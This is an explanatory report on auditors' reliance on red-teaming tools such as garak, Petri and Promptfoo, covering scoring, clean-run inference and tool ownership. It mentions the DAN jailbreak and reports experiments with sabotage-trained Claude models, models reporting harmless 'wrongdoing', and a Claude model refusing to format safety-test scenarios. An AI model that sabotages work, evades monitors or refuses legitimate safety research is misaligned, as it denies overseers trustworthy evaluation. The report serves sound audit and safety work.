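# How far auditors can trust automated red-teaming tools they did not build

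## What these tools do and what an auditor signs

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose to learn how it fails. A red-teamer might try to talk a chatbot into writing malware, or hide an instruction in an email so that an AI assistant sends a company's private data to a stranger. An *automated red-teaming tool* is software that sends many adversarial inputs to an AI system and judges whether the responses are failures. Auditors, who examine AI systems for the benefit of people outside the company that built them, increasingly use such tools, often ones they did not write. How far an auditor's signed conclusion can rely on such a tool depends first on what the tool does.

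### One attack, from prompt to percentage

garak is a free scanner for language models that the chipmaker NVIDIA maintains. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on network scanners, the programs that send packets to machines and analyse what comes back.

A single attack can illustrate the parts of a red-teaming tool. The "do anything now" prompt, or DAN, is a widely circulated jailbreak, a prompt that tries to get a model past its own restrictions. It starts in the *attack generator*, which produces the adversarial inputs, either from a fixed list or with a model. garak's attack generator is a collection of "probes", each aimed at one kind of weakness, and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* now lists more than 190. Other modules can paraphrase, encode or translate a prompt before the tool sends it.

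Code called the *harness* then connects the attacks to the target, supplies the target's prompts and simulated tools, and records what happens. garak sends each prompt five times by default, because a model's reply varies from one try to the next. The *scorer* labels each reply a success or a failure for the attack. For DAN, garak's scorer searches the reply for strings such as "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken". Some of garak's other scorers are trained classifiers, and many tools use a language model, called a *judge*, as the scorer.

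The last step is to divide the number of attack goals that the scorer counts as achieved by the total number of goals, which gives the *attack success rate* (ASR). In an example from garak's *Reading the results*, GPT-2, an old and small model, gives 20 replies to a probe for profanity. A keyword scorer that looks for insults involving animals passes all 20, and another that looks for slurs about mental disability passes 17. The same replies therefore have a failure rate of 0% or 15%, depending on what the scorer looks for.

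The success rate also depends on whether one counts replies or prompts. Suppose five prompts get five replies each, and each prompt breaks the model exactly once. The success rate is then 20% per reply and 100% per prompt. The per-prompt rate is relevant because an attacker can keep trying the same prompt. garak's *Reporting* gives formulas for both rates, and the tool prints both.

### A tool that improvises

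The AI company Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, and Meridian Labs now develops it with the UK AI Security Institute. Petri uses a language model that makes up the attack as it goes, instead of a list of prompts. Petri's documentation calls this model the "auditor", but this report uses "auditor model" to avoid confusion with human auditors.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows one scenario, which begins with a "seed instruction". This short paragraph tells the auditor model to play a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't know it, and to see whether the target will support destructive plans. The auditor model writes an ordinary system message for the target, then an opening message in which the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account tonight and drive to Nevada. The auditor model reads each reply from the target and writes the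 next message, for up to 30 turns. If a scenario needs tools, the auditor model declares them and makes up their results, so no real code runs.

The auditor model can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor model can try a softer version, such as a spontaneous road trip with no mention of savings. The abandoned branch stays in the auditor model's context but is removed from the target's.

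At the end, a judge model reads the whole transcript, including abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a set of behaviours. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, 38 behaviours are built in. In the documentation's example, the target gets a 6 for unprompted sycophancy and a 4 for concerning behaviour, each with a written justification that cites numbered messages. To get an attack success rate (ASR) from these scores, an auditor has to choose the score at which a transcript counts as a failure.

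| Part | In garak | In Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Attack generator | Probes, mostly fixed prompts | Auditor model working from a seed instruction |
| Harness | Code that runs probes and connects them to the target | Code that links the models, plus tool results the auditor model invents |
| Scorer | Detectors (keywords or classifiers) | Judge model |
| Result | Pass or fail, with a rate | Scores from 1 to 10, with reasons |

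Tools in this field commonly pair an attacker with a scorer. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, found this pairing in all four tools they compared, including garak. Fixed and improvised attacks overlap more than the table suggests, because garak also has some probes that adapt to the target's replies. Derczynski and colleagues added one because a set plan can make an audit brittle and covers only a small part of what a user could type. But an auditor model that improvises sometimes botches the scenario or repeats itself, so Petri's judge scores the quality of the test as well as the target's behaviour.

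### The conclusion, and why auditors borrow

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to provide assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The auditor signs the audit's conclusion, which might be that, under stated test conditions, a particular version of a company's assistant resisted attempts to extract customer records.

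Investors, insurers, policymakers, users, and the businesses and government agencies deciding whether to adopt a system all rely on such conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want adopters to use shared audits in place of their own investigations, and think an audit could later help an adopter show that it took reasonable care. Much of the underlying evidence is confidential, so most of these people will never read a transcript and have no way of noticing if the tool missed something. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so somebody has to repeat the tests.

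Writing every test from scratch takes a lot of labour, though an auditor might prefer it when so much depends on the result. Someone has to set up environments, write test cases and implement scoring, which Anthropic described at Petri's release as "substantial engineering effort". With Petri, a researcher can test a hypothesis with minutes of hands-on work, and a full default run takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model usage. A single garak probe can send thousands of prompts, more than a person would type.

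Auditors may also use an existing tool because they lack the skill to build one. Derczynski and colleagues wanted garak to suit security teams with little experience of building or testing AI systems. A shared tool also makes comparison possible. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran every target model through the same 181 seeds with two auditor models and three judges, producing 1,086 scores per target. An auditor's private test would produce a score with no others to compare it with. However, garak's *FAQ* states that its results do not have scientific validity, and scores from different probes are not comparable with each other.

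It is hard to say how often auditors borrow red-teaming tools. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 35 audit practitioners and a catalogue of 390 tools, cites an earlier survey of 152 practitioners in which 62% used existing tools and only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. The tools named in that survey test for fairness, so the 62% is at best a rough guide to red-teaming. The 35 interviewees often adapted existing tools or built their own, so a "borrowed" tool can be anything from an unmodified download to a heavily rewritten one.

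### The maker's choices come with the tool

A threat model describes the system under test, its weak points, and the circumstances and people that could turn those weak points into harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and concluded that a tool's technical features amount to a *built-in threat model*, meaning its maker's choice of which attacks and harms count. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. A bank worried about burglars gives the testers lockpicks and rope, while one worried about smooth talkers gives them personnel files. Testers with lockpicks will learn little about whether an employee can be talked into opening the vault, so if they fail to break in, the bank may feel safer than it is.

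garak's maker chose which weaknesses get a probe. The 2024 version had probes only in English, and Derczynski and colleagues left out problems in the wider system such as weak access controls. The maker also chose what counts as a failure. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model with no policy on what it may produce has no failures either, since the same output can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another. A detector applies its maker's idea of a failure all the same, and the auditor has to check that idea against the rules of the system under audit.

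Petri's equivalent choice is the mix of seed scenarios. The average score for deception, for example, depends on what proportion of the seeds could plausibly bring out deception, and Anthropic describes that proportion as "largely arbitrary". Adding more seeds that tempt a model to deceive will tend to raise the average, even though the model is the same. An auditor can write new seeds or new probes, but one who runs the defaults accepts the maker's view of what could go wrong, perhaps without having read those defaults.

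### Findings can be checked, clean runs have to be believed

When a tool reports a failure, the auditor can read the transcript to check it. garak logs every prompt, every reply and the score each reply received. Petri's judge ties each claim to a numbered message, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises opening the transcript whenever the quality scores indicate a possible problem with the test itself. Because the auditor can check the reported failure directly, it hardly matters here who wrote the tool or how good it is in general.

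Reading the transcripts establishes what the model did, but interpreting that behavior may take more work. Anthropic found that models placed in fictional companies sometimes tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The transcripts show that this happened, but not how often it would happen outside a simulation.

A *clean run*, in which the tool reports no failures, is a different kind of evidence because it has several possible explanations. The system may be sound, but it is also possible that the attack generator never produced an input that would have worked, that the harness garbled one, or that the scorer marked a successful attack as failed. Brokman and colleagues found that scorers mislabelled up to 37% of successful attacks. An auditor may catch some of the scorer's mistakes by reading the transcripts,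 but there are no transcripts of attacks the tool never sent.

To work out how much a clean run lowers the chance that a flaw is present, the auditor needs to know the tool's *detection rate*, the share of existing flaws that it finds. Suppose the auditor thinks a given flaw is as likely to be present as absent, and the tool never reports it falsely. If the tool finds such flaws nine times in ten, a clean run lowers the chance that the flaw is present from 50% to about 9%. If it finds them three times in ten, the chance falls only to about 41%. (For a starting probability *p* and a detection rate *d*, the chance after a clean run is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).)

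The flaws in a real system are not all known, so auditors usually estimate *d* with *planted flaws*, weaknesses they deliberately put into a test system. An auditor who plants 20 can count how many the tool misses. The scorer also makes errors. Its *true positive rate* is the share of real failures that it labels as failures, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless responses that it labels as failures. False positives take time to read. If the true positive rate is low, a run can look clean even though attacks succeeded. A second tool may help, but less than it seems to if the two have a *shared blind spot*, a flaw that several tools or auditors miss together more often than they would if their misses were independent.

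There is some direct evidence that a low harm score can be due to the tool rather than the model. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an auditing tool that attacks coding agents with real access to a computer, whereas Petri simulates every action. On Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, Petri produced a harm score of 13.0 and ANCHOR produced 82.1. Petri's score was still only 12.9 after ANCHOR's developers gave it their own tasks and a stronger auditor model. The developers had an interest in the outcome, and a model inside a real coding agent is arguably a slightly different target from a model in a simulation. Still, anyone who doubts the 82.1 could read the transcripts behind it, while an auditor who had only the 13.0 would have had little reason to look further.

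For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless versions. They ran an internal version of Petri on all five, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. The tool's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who did not know which models were which then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and identified all five correctly within two hours. The scores on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but averaging obscured it because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. The averages alone would have been enough to distinguish the saboteurs from the production model, which was better behaved.

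This experiment is a small piece of *tool validation*, which is evidence that a tool does what its user relies on it to do in a stated use. The use here was catching saboteurs that make no effort to hide, with a person reading the transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their models to conceal anything, so the experiment does not support trusting a clean run on a model that might be concealing something.

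## Recording who built each part and what can be inspected

Before running a tool someone else built, an auditor should record where it came from. The attack generator, the harness and the scorer need separate entries because different organisations often supply them. Each entry should list the component's author, current owner, maintenance funder, version and any underlying language model. It should also list what the auditor can read, what they can change, and what they could rerun in the same form next year.

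Few owners of red-teaming tools are disinterested. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) lists Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and Tencent's A.I.G. among the main open-source tools. All four owners sell AI models, or the chips and cloud services that run them. Tools also change owners. The security company Zscaler now owns the commercial tool SPLX, and its competitor CrowdStrike has announced a deal for another, Dreadnode. An auditor should therefore date the ownership record and check it again at the next audit.

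The usual argument for outside audits is that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). An outside auditor who evaluates a company using that company's own software only partly solves this problem.

### Promptfoo after the OpenAI deal

Promptfoo is a free tool that generates attacks on an AI application, sends them and grades the replies. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire the company that makes it. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool by then. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reported, citing Promptfoo's website, that those developers included teams at Anthropic and Google, which are rivals of OpenAI.

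OpenAI said it would keep building the open-source project and, according to The Next Web, also pledged to keep the current licence and support existing customers. Webster and D'Angelo promised to maintain the tool for "any AI model or application" and to keep supporting a range of model providers. In November 2026 the code still had its permissive MIT licence, and Promptfoo's documentation still shows users how to use a Claude model as the grader.

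The deal changed how OpenAI uses the tool. OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. OpenAI also publishes a guide for moving evaluations from its own Evals product to Promptfoo, which suggests that Promptfoo is becoming its standard testing tool.

For an auditor, the most important entry in the record is that many of the tests need more than the code anyone can download. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, each aimed at one kind of weakness, and in the free edition 114 of them depend on a server that Promptfoo runs. These include all the tests for bias and for attacks on coding agents. OpenAI inherited this design, since a code change that typpo (2025) submitted five months before the announcement of the deal already listed a new plugin as remote. Auditors who use these plugins once depended on a startup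 with 23 staff, and now depend on a company whose models, or whose competitors' models, may be the ones under audit.

According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, if the user has not set up another model provider, the server also receives the application's stated purpose, the user's email address and, for grading, each prompt with the target's reply. An auditor who used this default setup after promising to keep an OpenAI rival's unreleased model confidential would be sending that model's answers to a company that OpenAI owns.

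The auditor can avoid some of this. Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* describes how to grade with a different model, including one that runs on the auditor's own machine, while Promptfoo still generates the attacks. A paid edition keeps data confidential by running every plugin inside the customer's network, though OpenAI is still the supplier.

None of the announcements explains who inside OpenAI may see what the server receives, or whether the teams that train OpenAI's models may practise against the hosted attacks. An auditor should ask for both answers in writing. An auditor who cannot read the generator would have a hard time noticing if OpenAI went easy on its own models, though there is no need to suspect that it does.

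The tool saves its generated prompts to a file, so the auditor can read them and send the same prompts to models from two developers. This partial check rules out the generator having written weaker attacks for one of the models. It doesn't work for attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because the generator writes those during the run.

### Petri after the handover

Petri has changed owners. Anthropic built it on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free framework for evaluating language models, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

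Anthropic also used Petri to compare its own models with its competitors'. In its results for version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, while xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. As a precaution, Anthropic used an OpenAI model as one of the two auditors and used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Anthropic still maintained the seeds and the scoring rubric, and one of its models shared first place.

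In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Anthropic said this would help keep the tool "independent of any AI lab", so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible.

The handover changed who decides what goes into the next version, but it left Anthropic's existing work in place, and Meridian Labs describes the tool as based on that work. The examples in the documentation still use one Claude model as the auditor model and another as the judge. Someone who copied those settings to test a third Claude model would have Claude models both attacking the target and grading the result. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* shows that using other models takes only a change to the command, but the person running the audit has to think of doing it.

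Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover who will pay for the work or whether Anthropic keeps any say in it, so an auditor should ask Meridian Labs. Funding can be a problem even without a conflict of interest. Inspect Evals is a shared library of tests used by the UK institute, the evaluator METR and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI. According to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, the library's maintainers had to ask for $50,000 in bridge funding to keep operating.

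The record should also name people. J. J. Allaire led the development of Inspect at the UK institute, co-founded Meridian Labs in 2025 and is a visiting researcher at CAISI, according to the encyclopedia article *Joseph J. Allaire*. These overlapping roles are not improper and may well make the tools better, but they mean that Inspect, Petri and the institute's endorsement are not three independent reasons for confidence.

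For the two tools, the main entries look like this:

| Part | Who controls it | What the auditor can read | What the auditor can change or rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo's attack generator | OpenAI's subsidiary, for 114 of 157 plugins | The prompts it produces | Can resend saved prompts, but can't alter the hosted generator |
| Promptfoo's harness | The auditor, running open code | All of it | All of it |
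| Promptfoo's scorer | Open grading code, with a hosted model by default | The grading rules | Can swap the model |
| Petri's attack generator | Meridian Labs for the seeds, a model developer for the auditor model | The seeds and instructions | Can rewrite the seeds and swap the model |
| Petri's harness | Meridian Labs, on the UK institute's framework | All of it | All of it |
| Petri's scorer | Meridian Labs for the rubric, a model developer for the judge | The rubric and the judge's reasons | Can rewrite the rubric and swap the judge |

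Petri is clearly the more open of the two. However, when the auditor model and judge are commercial, an auditor can read their instructions and output but cannot inspect how their developers trained them.

### An assessor who used the developer's tool

The UK AI Security Institute has tested Anthropic's models with Anthropic's tool. Anthropic's release post, *Petri*, mentions that the institute used an early version of the tool on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) document a later case in more detail in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage research on AI safety. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, as the auditor model because it did best in early trials.

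Souly and colleagues modified Petri because its auditor model, when left to improvise, sometimes gave the target suspiciously convenient tools or invented results that looked obviously fake. They wrote a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools that imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They worked out what to imitate by intercepting the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic.

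Souly and colleagues also found a problem in their own instructions. One line gave the auditor model's ultimate goal as finding misalignment, and this sometimes led the auditor to make harmless tasks look sinister. It turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve students' homework instead of tutoring them, and targets sometimes refused. When the researchers removed that line and some related wording, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rose slightly for the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5. A human auditor who could not read the instructions would probably have blamed the target for the refusals.

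The scorer also needed checking. It flagged a small share of runs as sabotage, but when people read a sample of those, they found that every run in the sample was a false positive, usually because the target had a reasonable justification for doing a task in a less than ideal way. This gave Souly and colleagues good grounds to dismiss the flags, and they reported no confirmed sabotage. However, reading flagged transcripts can't reveal sabotage that the scorer missed, and they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

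The case also shows how much an assessor can depend on the developer's goodwill and model. The institute could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but Souly and colleagues note that they had less of its text to search. In separate work on the project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format descriptions of the test scenarios on the grounds that the research involved deception. An auditor whose tool runs on a commercial model should find out early which tasks that model will refuse.

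### What the auditor can't see, and what to ask for

Some makers keep their tool's attack set secret, so the auditor can't check coverage, meaning whether the attacks address the risks the audit is about. The auditor can reasonably request a list of attack categories, with the number of attacks in each, and a sample to read under a confidentiality agreement. The most useful substitute for the attack set is a full log of the prompts the tool sent during the audit. If the maker refuses to provide even that, the auditor can still test the tool on planted flaws.

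*Hidden scorer instructions* keep the auditor from comparing the tool's definition of a failure with the audit's. Promptfoo shows why these instructions are worth reading. The code change from typpo added a plugin that tries to trick a model into profanity through wordplay. The attacks come from the server, but the grading code is public, and it skips the rest of the grading when it detects a refusal. A reader can therefore see that a profane reply would pass if the code mistook it for a refusal. An auditor who can't get the instructions should ask for the raw transcripts and score a sample by hand. It also helps to give the tool replies that the auditor has already labelled and see where its scores differ from the labels.

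When the maker changes a tool without telling anyone (a *silent update*), nobody can repeat an old result or compare this year's score with last year's. Even announced changes can move scores. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic for version 2.0, several models scored lower on taking drastic action unprompted. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably overlooked the bait, which was now harder to spot. An auditor who didn't know about the change might have reported that the models had improved.

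Petri makes such changes easy to detect. The download page for Meridian Labs' version 3.0.9 identifies the exact source code behind the release and gives a hash of the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Version 2 is still available. Promptfoo also numbers its releases, but what happens on the server can change while the version number of the downloaded code stays the same.

For hosted parts, the auditor can ask for a dated change log and advance notice of updates. The auditor should also save the generated attacks. Promptfoo advises users to rerun existing tests and to generate new ones only when the configuration or the tests have to change. The auditor can also retest an old model alongside the new one, since a change in the old model's score probably means the test has changed. Lucas Sato of METR explained that when METR updated its task set, it retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet so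 that each chart compared models on a single version of the tasks.

Licence terms can restrict what an auditor may test or publish. The open-source version of Promptfoo has few such limits, but OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed product for large customers, which has stricter terms. Customers may test only what they own or are expressly authorised to test, and they need OpenAI's written permission to use the product to analyse or report vulnerabilities in open-source or other third-party code. Because almost all software contains open-source code, a literal reading of these terms suggests that an auditor who used the product on a rival's assistant might need OpenAI's consent to report the findings. The auditor should get that consent before starting, and it should cover criticism of the tool itself.

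Other companies' terms can also affect an audit. Meridian Labs warns that model providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. Red-teaming tools send many such requests, so an auditor should arrange an exemption first. Promptfoo's free edition is limited to 10,000 probes a month, even when the user supplies the models.

Publication rights are often negotiated. One of METR's reports was redacted after a review before publication. Sato defended the review, saying the redactions changed neither the report's conclusions nor its tone, but added that the report was not meant as "a robust formal oversight artifact". An audit that investors or regulators will rely on needs firmer terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four outside organisations working within the company, has protocols for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication.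 An auditor could ask a tool's owner for similar protocols.

When auditors cannot inspect something themselves, their last resort is a written answer from the company. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" during its evaluation of GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The reliability of such an answer depends on the honesty and knowledge of the person who gives it, but it commits the company to a specific statement that later evidence could contradict.

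### Open tools and secret tests

Using only open-source tools would help, but it would not be enough. Souly and colleagues could rebuild the part of Petri that they found unrealistic, and *A Multi-Agent Extension for Petri* describes how another outsider added to it. But an open licence covers only the code that the maker publishes. Promptfoo is open-source, yet most of its plugins run on a private server. Even published code may not have been read by anyone competent to assess it.

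Making a test public also lets developers train against it. Petri's 170 or so seeds and its scoring rubric are public, and a developer can train against them without copying them into the training data. If a company runs Petri on every model before release and fixes whatever it finds, its models will gradually get better at Petri's scenarios and may or may not get better at anything else. An auditor who then runs the same seeds learns less from a good score than the first person to use them did.

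METR's main measure of AI ability uses a set of mostly technical tasks called HCAST. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* estimated that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in that measure carry some risk of contamination, meaning that models may have seen them in training, and that about a third have public solutions. Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, and Transformer points out that this effect is hard to correct for because it varies across tasks. In a safety test, a model that remembers the approved response would look safer than it is.

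Secrecy protects a test from this, but it also makes the test's mistakes harder to find. If the line that made harmless tasks look sinister had been in a secret tool, its users would have had little chance of noticing it. Outsiders also can't judge whether the maker of a secret test included the attacks that its own models handle badly.

It is usually better to make the harness and rubric public and keep the particular attacks private, so that outsiders can examine the tool but the developer can't prepare its model for those attacks. Petri allows this because an auditor can point it at a folder of unpublished seeds without changing anything else. A second auditor could read the private seeds under a confidentiality agreement, so that someone other than their author has checked them.

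Petri can expose private seeds, though, because it passes each one to the auditor model. If that is a commercial model, the company that runs it receives the seed. The target's developer usually sees the resulting conversation as well, since the target normally runs on its servers. An auditor who tests a Claude model with another Claude model would be showing Anthropic both. Running the auditor model on the auditor's own hardware is safer, or the auditor could at least choose a model from a different company than the target's developer. The auditor should also get the developer to agree in writing not to train on the audit traffic, and should replace seeds after a few uses.

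## Deciding how much of the conclusion may rest on the tool

How far an auditor can rely on a tool depends on more than who built it. It also depends on what an error by the tool would do to the conclusion, and on whether anything else would catch that error, so the same scanner may need very little checking in one audit and a great deal in another. Aircraft makers, car makers and financial auditors also rely on software they didn't write, and they have had much longer to work out how much to check it.

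### Aircraft: inserting an error or missing one

Makers of aircraft software usually follow a standard called DO-178C, whose levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to D, for software whose failure would be minor. A companion standard, DO-330, covers *tool qualification*, the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for its job. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts both standards as one way, though not the only way, to comply with its rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

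According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the purpose of qualification is to ensure that a tool provides at least as much confidence as the processes it eliminates, reduces or automates. The tool is therefore judged against the work people would have done without it.

The main distinction is between tools that can insert an error, such as a program that turns a design into code, and tools that can only fail to detect one, such as a program that checks finished code. If a code generator mistranslates the design, the error goes straight into the aircraft. There are five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The table combines the levels given by the FAA and by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

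| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team has cut back other checks because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when the other checks remain | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, gives the example of a program that checks whether code follows a coding standard. If the team uses the result only to show that the code follows the standard, TQL-5 is enough. If the team also used a clean result to justify skipping some other check, the same program would need the stricter TQL-4 on level A or B software. Pothon explains that aircraft software passes through several filters, and skipping a check removes one.

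TQL-4 also requires more from the tool's maker. At TQL-5, users can do all the work themselves by writing down what they need the tool to do, installing and testing it where it will run, and checking whether any of its known problems matter. TQL-4 adds a description of everything the tool does, some detail about its architecture, and evidence that the tool matches the description. A team that can't get these from the maker may still use the tool at TQL-5 and claim less for it. An auditor with a closed red-teaming tool could likewise rest less of the conclusion on the tool when its maker reveals less.

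Under DO-330, the maker of a commercial tool can verify it against the maker's own specification, but the user must still confirm that the specification fits the project and that the tool works in the user's setup. A qualification covers only one project, although Pothon notes that teams can reuse much of the evidence. If the tool or its environment changes, the team must analyse what the change affects.

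Teams can skip qualification if someone independently verifies the tool's output. For tools that can miss errors, *FTP 1055*, an informational paper on these standards, adds the condition that the verification must also cover the activity the tool replaces. Reviewing the bugs a checker reports won't reveal the ones it missed. Likewise, to verify a red-teaming run that found no problems, someone would have to repeat some of the attacking.

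A red-teaming tool doesn't alter the model it attacks, but it can insert errors into the audit report. If the auditor copies an attack success rate straight from the tool, any scoring mistake goes into the signed document. The tool can also miss errors. Tools that can only miss errors get lenient treatment because other checks can catch what they miss, but an audit that consists of one tool run has no other checks.

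### Cars: impact and detection

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, treats inserted and missed errors alike. Under part 8 of the standard, a development team gives each tool two ratings, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* sets out. *Tool impact* is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into safety-related work nor let one through, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if the team has high confidence that something would prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. The two ratings give a *tool confidence level* (TCL):

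| | TD1 (high confidence) | TD2 (medium confidence) | TD3 (all other cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 (no possible impact) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 (possible impact) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while tools at TCL2 and TCL3 do. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that TCL1 means either that the tool has no impact on safety or that the user's existing processes are very likely to catch its errors, so a mediocre tool can be at TCL1 if it is used in a careful process. The names are a little misleading, because even an excellent tool is at TCL3 if nobody checks it.

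This scheme suits red-teaming better than the aircraft one, since a tool that can only miss flaws still ends up at TCL3 if nothing else would find them. Its weak point is the detection rating, which is a judgement with no number attached. A team that wants to avoid qualification has a reason to choose TD1. An auditor can guard against this by naming the check that would catch each kind of miss. It isn't enough to assume that human testers would catch a miss if they never try that kind of attack.

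### Financial audits: flagged items and everything else

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. It has rules on "technology-assisted analysis", in which auditors use software to examine a company's electronic records, for instance by comparing every invoice with the shipping data. The rules apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025.

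Under the PCAOB rules in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), auditors who identify items for investigation while testing individual records should determine whether those items point to misstatements or to weak controls. If they selected only certain items for testing, they must also consider whether the remaining items could reasonably contain a material misstatement, and do further tests if so. If they use one procedure for several purposes, they should achieve each purpose. A red-teaming run that began as a search for leads would therefore count as evidence of safety only if it also met the requirements for such evidence.

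Some commenters asked the PCAOB whether an auditor has to do more when software examines every record and flags nothing. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary, but said that an auditor who had matched invoices to shipments using the company's own data might also need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as purchase orders. A red-teaming auditor is in a weaker position, because software can read all of a company's invoices but no tool can send every possible prompt. A clean run on a small selection of attacks therefore shouldn't automatically suffice either.

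These rules don't cover AI or how a firm evaluates its tools. The PCAOB leaves those to other projects and to its quality control standard, QC 1000, which takes effect on December 15, 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). The international equivalent is ISQM 1, and the UK version requires firms to set objectives for obtaining, maintaining and using tools appropriately. The law firm RPC notes in *The risks and rewards of AI* that the firm and the partner in charge keep full responsibility for audit quality when they use AI tools.

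The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, looked at what firms actually do. For the FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), it reviewed the six largest firms, mostly using information from 2024. All six tested tools before using them in audits, but there were gaps:

- Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification documents. Others said they covered these in training or guidance.
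- Most firms used the same certification process whatever the tool's risk.
- Firms usually recertified a tool only when it changed, and typically relied on the tool's owner to notice that a change called for it. One firm required recertification at least every three years.
- No firm formally measured whether its tools improved audits. Where firms monitored use, it was mainly to count how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing.

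The first gap is the most serious for a borrowed tool, because its testers may know about a weakness that its users don't. Because of the last gap, nobody can cite these firms as proof that certifying tools improves audits. The review is better evidence of which steps busy professionals skip.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) ties the checking a tool needs more closely to how auditors use it. In one of its two hypothetical examples, a language model summarises a company's board minutes to help auditors spot risks. The auditors still have to read the minutes, so the firm can tolerate some mistakes in the summaries. In the other, a model scores contracts for risk, and auditors test only those above a threshold. Nobody reviews the scores contract by contract, so the firm has to rely much more on how well the tool did in testing. The auditors must also watch for signs that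 the unselected contracts are riskier than expected.

### One red-teaming tool, three uses

Suppose an auditor plans to use Petri in determining whether a bank's AI assistant reveals one customer's records to another. The table applies the logic of the older schemes to three ways of using Petri, though the matches are approximate.

| Use | If Petri misses a flaw | Closest match | Checks before relying on it |
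|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting leads to a human tester | The tester's own attacks should find it | No qualification for aircraft, TCL1 for cars | Reproduce each lead on the real assistant; carry out the full manual test plan anyway |
| Supplying one of several lines of evidence | Another line may find it | TQL-5 for aircraft, TCL2 for cars | Write down what Petri covers; test it in the audit's own setup; compare its scores with human labels; read some low-scoring transcripts; list which line would catch which flaw |
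| Serving as the sole ground for "no serious failure found" | Nothing finds it | TQL-4 for aircraft, TCL3 for cars | All of the above, plus a detection rate measured on planted flaws of each kind the conclusion covers, repeated runs, an independent reviewer, and a retest after any change |

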